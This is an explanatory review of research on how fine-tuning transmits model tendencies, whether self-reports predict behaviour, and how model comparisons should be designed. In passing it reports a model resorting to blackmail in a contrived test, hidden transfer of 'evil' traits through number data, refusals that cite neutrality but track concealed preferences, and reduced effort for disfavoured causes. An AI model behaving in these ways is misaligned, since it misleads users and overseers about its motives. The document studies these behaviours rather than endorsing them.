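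Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They found no transfer when they trained all the parameters. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, found transfer with full fine-tuning, but only after adjusting the learning rate and using far more data, up to a million examples. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier, at least with number sequences, but isn't essential to it.

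### Tendencies that come from a teacher's answers

Developers usually train models on ordinary answers, not random numbers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* used this more realistic setting to trace three tendencies of Gemini 3 Flash. The model often doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed negative emotions when a user repeatedly said it was wrong. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, changing only which models had written the answers.

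The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on the source of the answers. It also seemed to depend on the base model, since Olmo's base model showed much less of it after training on the same data. These three tendencies of one assistant therefore had at least two sources.

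Removing the most relevant examples didn't remove the tendencies. For 734 of the prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's eliminated the doubts about the date, but deleting the examples had almost no effect. Replacing and deleting the answers to 540 role-play prompts had the same effects on blackmail. The remaining Gemini answers apparently still encouraged the behaviour, so a developer who sees no sign of a teacher's habits in a dataset can't assume it is free of them.

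### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's answers on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models they had trained to write insecure code then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that researchers understand little about how fine-tuning generalises.

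Even training on number sequences can have this effect. Dong, Liu and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model instructed to be evil. Language models judged 2.0% of a control student's answers to 300 test prompts unsafe, compared with 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 sequences and 33.7% for one trained on 40,000. When asked for a way to make money quickly, the control suggested selling unused items, while the student trained on the most data suggested an online scam.

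The change is broad but uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The original model therefore affects where the misalignment appears, even though the fine-tuning causes it. A profile measured before fine-tuning is a poor substitute for testing the fine-tuned model, even on subjects its fine-tuning data never mentioned.

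### What survives, and what a family shares

A model retains some of what it learns early in training even when its answers change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal directions associated with four character traits within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. Post-training, especially DPO, suppressed the model's expression of these traits, but the directions could still steer the finished assistant towards them. A tendency that no longer appears in a model's questionnaire answers may therefore return after further training or under a different prompt.

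How much of the earlier training survives also depends on the subject of the later training. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on texts about compassion for animals, then gave it post-training on either general helpfulness or coding. On English questions about animals, the coding version scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness version. Coding examples probably did less to change how the model answers moral questions.

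The evidence that late pretraining affects values more generally is weaker. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that changing the last part of the pretraining text consistently affected how later training changed refusals. But in its test of sycophancy, the ranking of the models reversed when the researchers scored the answers differently. They concluded that the effect was specific to refusals.

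Models in the same "family" can share a base model, post-training data, a teacher or only a brand name, and what can be predicted about their answers depends on which of these they share. Models with a common base may keep similar cognitive biases after different fine-tuning, but their opinions can diverge within a few hundred training steps. Base and post-trained versions of Llama differed in the tests of worldviews and politics described earlier, so a political profile of Meta's own Llama assistant is weak evidence about a version that another company has fine-tuned. Two assistants with unrelated base models may also answer alike because both learned from GPT-3.5's conversations, and a maker could switch to a new base model but keep its assistant's answer profile by reusing the old training answers.

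## Do a model's answers predict what it does elsewhere?

A model can give stable answers to a questionnaire and still behave differently in a real task. For example, it might strongly disagree every time that women are too easily offended, but still write job references that describe women as warm and men as brilliant. A questionnaire helps someone choose a model for recruitment only if it has *predictive validity*, meaning that its scores predict behaviour in a different task.

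Some studies of predictive validity compare models to test whether the one with the highest score also shows the most of the corresponding behaviour. Only this kind of study tests whether a published profile helps people choose between models. Other studies test whether a single model's answers and behaviour vary together across prompts or topics.

### Low scores for sexism, stereotyped letters

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared test answers with behavior elsewhere for 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They gave each model established human tests of sexism, racism and moral values, running each test five times.

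The tests were moderately reliable. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed those of 144 American participants, and ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon made little difference. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect. Only 19% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers on the sexism test stayed the same, and only 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's on the racism test. The scores also correlated roughly as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher for racism tended to score higher for sexism (a correlation of 0.47).

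The researchers then paired each test with a realistic user task. For sexism, models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who described themselves as white or Black. The score was the gap between the two groups' recommendations on an index of income, rent, poverty and similar measures. For morality, models gave advice on everyday dilemmas. The researchers excluded one model because it followed the instructions too poorly, which left 16.

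Test scores for sexism and racism correlated negatively with behaviour, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

Capability could produce the negative correlation between test scores and the housing gap by affecting both, even if low scores don't cause bad behaviour. In the Qwen2.5 family, the housing gap rose from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Gemma 3 1B had a gap of almost zero, perhaps because it has too little information about American neighbourhoods to discriminate between them. Larger models may also be better at identifying the acceptable answers on a racism test. If capability correlates at −0.7 with test scores and at +0.7 with the housing gap, scores and gap will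 correlate at −0.49 even if they are unrelated among models of equal capability. A low score still offers a landlord or tenant no reassurance about how a model will behave.

The measure of sexist behaviour is also flawed, because it can count pronouns as stereotyping. For each of five categories of words, it compares the odds of finding them in letters for women and for men, then averages the five ratios, so a score of 1 should mean no stereotyping. But the list of stereotypically female words in the paper's appendix includes "her" and "him" and omits "his". Suppose a model writes two 400-word letters that differ only in the name and pronouns, each with ten possessive pronouns, three object pronouns and ten other words from the list. The woman's letter contains 23 listed words and the man's 13, an odds ratio of about 1.8. Averaged with four ratios of 1, this gives 1.16. The models' real scores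 ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, so some of the differences between them could come from how often they use pronouns.

Sixteen models are also too few to detect a modest link between these tests and these tasks. Even if there were no link, the correlation across 16 models would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.26. The study can rule out a strong positive correlation, but it could easily miss one of 0.2.

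### Questionnaires and realistic replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared models' questionnaire profiles with the replies the models are likely to give users. They tested eight open-weight models on two questionnaires about values and two about the Big Five. They also used 104 real queries, including requests to chatbots and letters to an advice column, each with five candidate replies.

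An earlier study had asked 681 people how closely these replies matched their own thinking, and had given the same people questionnaires. A reply counted towards a value or trait if people's ratings of it correlated with their scores by more than 0.3. If $n$ replies count towards a value, and $a_i$ is one of them and $q_i$ the query it answers, the model's score for that value is the average of their log-probabilities:

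$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i \mid q_i)$$

Each method ranks the ten values and the five traits from strongest to weakest within a model. The table shows the average correlation between rankings.

| | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

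Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how transparent the questionnaires are. A model can easily tell what an item measures, so it can give every item on that subject the same desirable answer. On the 40-item values questionnaire, the value that an item measured explained up to 72% of the variance in a model's scores, compared with 23% for random groups of items. It explained at most 7% of the variance in the log-probabilities of replies, with 4% expected by chance. Personas such as "right-wing" moved questionnaire answers in the direction seen in real people, but their effects on the replies were inconsistent.

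Song and colleagues suggest that stable dispositions may not exist in these models, but the low agreement could also come from the scoring method. A reply's probability depends on its length, subject and phrasing as well as the values it expresses, so an unusual phrase in one benevolent reply would lower a model's score for benevolence. The published formula also has no minus sign for replies that appealed to people with low scores, so any such replies would count in the wrong direction. A cleaner test would compare two replies to the same query that differ only in the value they express.

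### Does an agreeable model give in more easily?

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested personality scores against behaviour in experiments adapted from psychology. They gave 12 post-trained models, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control. The models then did four tasks:

- In a card game, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones.
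- In a test of implicit bias, they matched names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- In a test of honesty, they answered factual questions and rated their confidence, once at first and again on review.
- In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction found in people, and guessing would give 50%. The scores may therefore have some connection with behaviour, but not the one the traits' names suggest. The larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often, in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the last figure was clearly above chance.

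Giving the models a persona changed their self-reports much more than their behavior. An agreeable persona greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no significant effect on sycophancy in the main analysis.

The results for individual models come from comparing each model's answers with its behaviour across three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs. If a model describes itself almost the same way each time, its scores vary too little to predict changes in its behaviour. The correlation can therefore be weak within individual models even if it is strong between models.

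### How well should self-reports predict behaviour?

People's personality scores are also weak predictors of what they do in a particular situation. In a follow-up by much of the same team, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite research that puts the correlation at rarely more than about 0.20. Questions about a specific intention do better, at about 0.47. If scores and behaviour both follow bell curves and correlate at $r$, the probability that the higher scorer of two respondents also shows more of the behaviour is

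$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 56% for a correlation of 0.20 and 66% for 0.47. A broad personality test would therefore be a poor way to choose between two models, even if it worked as well on models as it does on people.

The follow-up gave 11 models similar tasks and compared Big Five questions with questions about intentions. A Big Five question might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while an intention question asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the intention questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, excluding the test of implicit bias. The correlation for Big Five answers was no higher than 0.07.

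Most real uses of a model don't begin with a questionnaire, so the researchers also put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The table gives the correlations for the main intention-type measure. It also shows how consistent the self-reports and the behaviour each were between the two arrangements.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Repeatability of self-report | Repeatability of behaviour |
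|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The result for sycophancy suggests that the questions influenced the behaviour they appeared to predict. For Qwen 235B, sycophancy with the questionnaire in view correlated at −0.96 with sycophancy without it, so the model's behaviour across settings almost reversed. The same model had the best result in *The Personality Illusion*. Its overall correlation fell from 0.72 in a shared conversation to −0.14 in separate ones. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation, at about 0.65 each.

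Reliability limits predictive validity. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the self-report and the behaviour, random error keeps the correlation between them below about

$$\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

If the repeatability figures are treated as reliabilities, the correlation can be at most 0.60 for honesty, 0.71 for implicit bias and 0.31 for the card game. These limits are rough because the questionnaire was present in one arrangement and absent in the other. Still, the correlations for honesty and implicit bias are close to their limits, while nothing could have predicted sycophancy because the behaviour didn't repeat. A low correlation can therefore be caused by the task, and a risk task can have its own response bias, such as a preference for one answer position.

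On the implicit bias test, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias in a given setting produced more stereotyped matches. An auditor who took these reports at face value would be misled, because they are useful only when reversed. Kocielnik and colleagues consider the result consistent with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern, but the human correlations they cite are much weaker.

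Post-training may help explain why self-reports and behaviour diverge. It rewards acceptable answers to direct questions, and Jung and colleagues suggest that an item about women taking offence triggers safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. Han and colleagues found that post-trained models described themselves more consistently than base models did. But they gave the behavioural tasks only to post-trained models, so they can't show that post-training changed self-description more than conduct. Comparing each base model with its post-trained version on both self-reports and behavioural tasks would show whether it did.

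### Preferences predict advice better than effort

The strongest positive results come from asking models what they prefer. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time. These preferences correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the advice the models gave in separate conversations, where a user asked which of two recipients to give money to. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation between their preferences and the amounts they gave was 0.80 to 0.91.

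Preferences also predicted refusals, as all five models more often declined to give donation advice when it involved recipients they ranked low. Three of the models cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals about their least preferred recipients but in only 1% to 2% of those about their favourites. A user who saw a single refusal could not tell that a preference was involved.

These correlations are high partly because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. They also describe rankings within each model, so if all five models prefer the same recipients, knowing one model's preferences would be little help in predicting how its advice differs from another's.

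The same preferences had little effect on how well models performed. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred recipients.

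They found no effect on two sets of agentic tasks, in which models used tools to research questions or solve hacking challenges. But this test could not have detected an effect as small as the one on the reading test. On the research tasks, each model made 1,325 attempts for its favourite recipients and 1,325 for its least favourite. If the attempts are independent, the difference in success rates has a standard error of up to 2 percentage points, about three times the effect on the reading test.

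*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives stronger evidence against an effect on quality. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges who didn't know the outcome chose the work done for a highly preferred one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could do better, since work written after a direct appeal for greater effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to some consequences. Work that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed refusals.

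Preferences may affect behavior more in longer tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. This need not conflict with the other results, since a model could give up sooner on some tasks without writing worse essays. But given this finding, it is unsafe to conclude from the null results that preferences never affect agents.

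Economic games also give a mixed result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then used them to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predicted and actual choices differed most consistently in how much money the models themselves would earn. The effect of the mismatch on the partner's earnings and the environment varied by game and model.

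### Which measurements have predicted behaviour?

Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by making models choose a task and then do it. *AI Revealed Preferences* tested 20 models this way. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, a form of sycophancy that a test of their answers alone would miss. But different models' rankings of question types typically correlated at about 0.79, so these choices reflect what language models have in common more than what is particular to any one of them.

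Slama and colleagues describe a study by Chiu and colleagues (2025) in which the values that models put first in dilemmas were also related to their results on HarmBench, a separate safety test. The study looked at differences between models, which is what someone choosing a model needs, but it covered safety risks and not everyday requests.

Evidence conflicts on whether a model's word associations predict its decisions. Slama and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues (2025) that a model's implicit associations predicted discriminatory decisions, but warn that measuring both in one session may have let the first task influence the second. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites a counterexample in which GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favour men when selecting people for them. A high masculinity rating for "engineer"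 is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat applicants.

| What researchers measured | What it predicted | Where it failed or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and attitude questionnaires | Very little | Risk-taking, sycophancy, reference letters, housing advice |
| Questions about a specific intention | Honesty in a separate conversation; implicit bias, in reverse | Sycophancy in a separate conversation |
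| Preferences between outcomes | Donation advice and related refusals | Quality of writing; little or mixed effect on reading accuracy |
| Choices in value conflicts | Results on a safety test | Everyday requests |
| Word associations | Discriminatory decisions, perhaps only in the same session | GPT-4o's choice of job candidates |
| Probabilities of free-text replies | Not yet tested against other tasks | Low agreement with questionnaires |
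| Behaviour in a task | The same behaviour later, for implicit bias | Sycophancy after a change of context |

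## How should a comparison between models be designed?

Suppose a researcher can send 200 queries to each of several models and wants to know which model is the most cautious. The researcher could ask 20 items ten times each in the same wording, ask them once in each of ten wordings, or ask 200 different items once each. These designs use the same number of queries but can differ greatly in how well they distinguish the models. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, helps researchers choose among them.

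The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the scores should distinguish, and then decides which conditions could acceptably vary. Here the object is the model, and the conditions are the items, prompts and runs. The theory treats the 20 items as a sample of all the items that would have served equally well, and treats the prompts and runs the same way. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial on the method in which the objects are students' texts and the models are raters. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), the object is the model, as it is here.

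A pilot study then estimates how much each source contributes to the variance in answers. The signal is $\sigma_m^2$, the variance of the models' true averages. The sources of error are the model-by-item effects, with variance $\sigma_d^2$, each model's own reactions to particular prompts, with variance $\sigma_g^2$, and the remainder, $\sigma_e^2$. If every model answers $n_i$ items under $n_p$ prompts, with $n_r$ runs of each combination, the error variance of a model's average is

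$$\sigma_{\text{error}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i\,n_p\,n_r}$$

The *generalizability coefficient* measures how dependable the averages are for telling the models apart:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often aim for 0.8. The formula doesn't include the consensus on each item, because every model answers the same items and the consensus cancels when we compare the models.

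### The same 200 queries, spent differently

In an invented example, the variance is 0.04 between models, 0.20 for model-by-item effects, 0.10 for model-by-prompt effects and 0.30 for the remainder. With 20 items, one prompt and ten runs, the error variance is 0.20/20 + 0.10/1 + 0.30/200 = 0.1115, so the coefficient is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.1115), or 0.26. With ten prompts and one run, the error variance is 0.20/20 + 0.10/10 + 0.30/200 = 0.0215, and the coefficient is 0.65.

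| Items | Prompts | Runs | Queries per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 200 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 200 | 0.65 |
| 42 | 21 | 1 | 882 | 0.80 |

Repeating the single prompt ten times barely raises the coefficient, because extra runs shrink only the last term, which was already small. Adding items doesn't help much either, since even with unlimited items the coefficient under one prompt can't exceed 0.04 / 0.14, or 0.29. For a fixed number of queries, a new wording is at least as useful as a rerun, because it also produces a new random draw.

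The formula simplifies the remainder by assuming that reruns reduce all of it. Part of it may be a model's repeatable reaction to one item in one particular wording, which reruns can't reduce. Kishore gives this reaction a separate term. If it made up the whole remainder of 0.30, the design with ten runs would score 0.24 instead of 0.26, while the design with ten prompts would stay at 0.65.

Real models can be noisier than those in the example. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, under ten prompts with 100 runs each. The first four rows of the table give the reported shares of variance (the model-by-prompt share for the number of ideas is the remainder after subtracting the other three). The last three rows apply the formula to those shares, without an item term because there was only one item.

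| | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompts | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Coefficient with 1 prompt, 1 run | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Coefficient with 1 prompt, 10 runs | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Coefficient with 10 prompts, 1 run | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Reruns help much more here, especially for the number of ideas, but ten prompts still do better than ten runs of one prompt. Some prompts added a creative persona or asked for step-by-step reasoning rather than only rewording the request, and this probably increased the model-by-prompt share. With only one item, we can't tell whether the same models would have the most original ideas about another object, such as a brick.

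### What the coefficient depends on

The coefficient depends on which models are compared as well as on the test. Adding one very unusual model increases the variance between models, which raises the coefficient without making any score more precise. Anand analysed 350,000 judgements of answers from 14 models, each under three prompt configurations. When the analysis covered only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of the four sets of questions.

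For this reason, Anand recommends also reporting the smallest difference between two models that the test can detect:

$$1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

In the invented example, the smallest detectable difference between two models is 0.93 with one prompt and 0.41 with ten. The models' true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, so even the better 200-query design can separate only models at least about two standard deviations apart.

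A coefficient for ranking models is also a poor guide to the reliability of their score levels. If two studies use different items and prompts, the models' consensus on those items no longer cancels out, and Kishore uses a stricter coefficient that counts it as error. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different providers score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The average of the seven models reached a coefficient of 0.80 on ten measures for ranking the calls, but on only five for the level of the scores. The models were rating calls in this study, but the same distinction applies when the models themselves are being measured, so a table can rank models correctly even though its scores aren't comparable with those in another paper.

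### Finding the largest source of error

The best way to allocate queries depends on the test, so a pilot study is worthwhile. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the sources of error in several evaluations, including AILuminate and MMLU. In AILuminate, a safety benchmark from Messing's employer, MLCommons, three models judged whether 141 responses were safe. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of judges. The table gives each source's share of the error variance in the average score.

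| Source | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% | – |
| Judge-by-item | 16.7% | – |
| Judge-by-prompt | 12.4% | – |
| Items in the same category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Differences between categories | under 5% | 7.7% |
| Model-by-item | – | 10.5% |
| Differences between tested models | – | 6.7% |
| All prompt effects | – | 2.7% |

On the safety benchmark, adding judges was the best use of extra money. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs reduced it by about another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the one-judge, one-prompt design. At the original budget, the best design reduced the standard error by 9%, so most of the 49% reduction came from the larger budget.

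On MMLU, the best use of the budget was to ask more questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design planned from the pilot with the same budget. At large budgets, the planned design also had about half the error of one that asked each question once. But only 200 questions were available in that comparison, so the simpler design ran out and could not improve further, while the planned design went on to use new prompts. The full exam has about 14,000 questions, so planning would probably reduce error less for a researcher who used all of it.

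These shares describe the error in an average score, but some of that error doesn't affect a comparison between models. A strict judge lowers every model's score, so strictness cancels out. A judge's preference for particular models does not, and Messing acknowledges that the analysis doesn't capture it. Anand did estimate this preference, for judges who scored answers from 0 to 5. With one judge drawn only from current models, the coefficient on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, could not exceed 0.80 however many questions the models answered. Including weaker and older judges lowered that limit to 0.60. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised it to 0.99, although this test covered only 11 systems. Changing what judges are asked to do can therefore improve a comparison more than giving the models more questions.

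### Which prompts count as equivalent?

Averaging over prompts makes sense only if they are different wordings of the same request. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings that differ only in irrelevant features, such as the order of the instructions, and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before data collection begins. If the experts checked later, a researcher who had seen the results could drop the prompts that gave inconvenient answers.

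A single faulty prompt can dominate the result. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. Without that prompt, wording accounted for 2.7% of the error variance. Including it and marking the unfinished answers wrong would have raised the share to 70%, and a reader might have concluded that the models were extremely sensitive to wording.

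Claims about particular items need several prompts too. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on 2,365 school science questions under 32 prompt configurations and measured how reliably the results showed which questions each model found difficult. Reliability under one configuration was at most 0.65 for every model, while the average over all 32 reached at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. Usually far fewer than 32 are enough. If one prompt has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ equivalent prompts has

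$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

so four prompts with a reliability of 0.5 each would reach 0.8 together.

### Errors that more queries won't remove

A precise average can still be biased. Unless half the items on a questionnaire are reverse-keyed, response bias counts as part of the variance between models, so the coefficient could be 0.95 for a test that measures little besides that bias. Kishore built a similar flaw into simulated data by making the model raters reward longer texts. The raters still agreed closely with human scores, and neither that agreement nor the coefficient revealed the flaw. Kishore detected it only by testing directly for an effect of length.

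A comparison should also control the order of options. In Anand's paired comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so comparing them doesn't cancel it out. The median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons of this kind was only 7.0 points, but only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled the order. Showing each item equally often in every order works better than random shuffling, which leaves noise.

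Researchers should record refusals as a separate outcome for each model and item. Occasional missing answers do little harm if they are random. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, none of the variance estimates changed by more than 0.001. But models refuse questions on some subjects much more often than others, and filling those gaps with a neutral score treats a refusal as a neutral opinion. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused a question on national pride. When they replaced the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, the model's nearest neighbours on the cultural map were countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. It is safer to compare scores only on the items that every model answered, and to publish refusal rates beside the scores.

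A comparison should also use fixed versions of commercial models. Lin cites research in which GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. If a provider updates a model during a study, the early and late answers come from different models under the same name. Researchers should request a specific version, record the dates, and question all the models over the same period.

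Each repeated run must also get a new response from the model. In Anand's first attempt, the service that relayed the queries saved its responses, and 99.8% of the repeated judgements were copies of earlier ones. This made the noise appear to be zero. Lin suggests turning such storage off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt.

### How many independent models are there?

Testing several models from each maker helps to show whether a difference is between the makers or only between two particular models. If a maker's models have a standard deviation of 0.2, the maker's average has a standard error of 0.2 when based on one model and 0.1 when based on four. Comparisons within a family are also useful. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o's answers were much noisier than GPT-4o-mini's. They argue that such differences are more informative than differences between families, because models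 in the same family have roughly the same training data and general ability.

A confidence interval that leaves out a source of error can be badly misleading, and more data may make it worse. Messing simulated estimates based on one judge and one prompt for pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. With 2,000 pairs, the 95% intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time, because the extra pairs had narrowed them around the result for that judge and prompt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the variation between the programs that ran the models, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

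For a claim about particular models, such as "Claude Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on these items", the uncertainty comes from items, prompts and runs. The models themselves count as a sample when the claim is about models in general, such as "Larger models are more cautious". Each model is then one independent case, so a study with five models and 10,000 answers from each has only five cases. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptions of those models alone. The variance between models is also hard to estimate from so few. In Kishore's simulation, the estimate from three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

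Related models add less information than their number suggests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn that counting fine-tuned or merged versions of one base model as independent makes leaderboard results look too precise. If $M$ models belong to families of $k$ models each, and scores within a family correlate at $\rho$, the number of independent models they are worth is about

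$$\frac{M}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Twenty models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth 20 / 3.4, or about six.

One way to calculate the uncertainty is to draw models at random from the panel, with replacement, repeat the analysis many times and see how much the result varies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* obtained its intervals this way. When models are related, it is better to draw whole families, although this becomes unreliable with only a few families. Another way is to fit a multilevel statistical model with separate terms for families, models, items and prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models of this general kind in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. The UK's AI Security Institute has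 developed HiBayES, a framework for fitting them.
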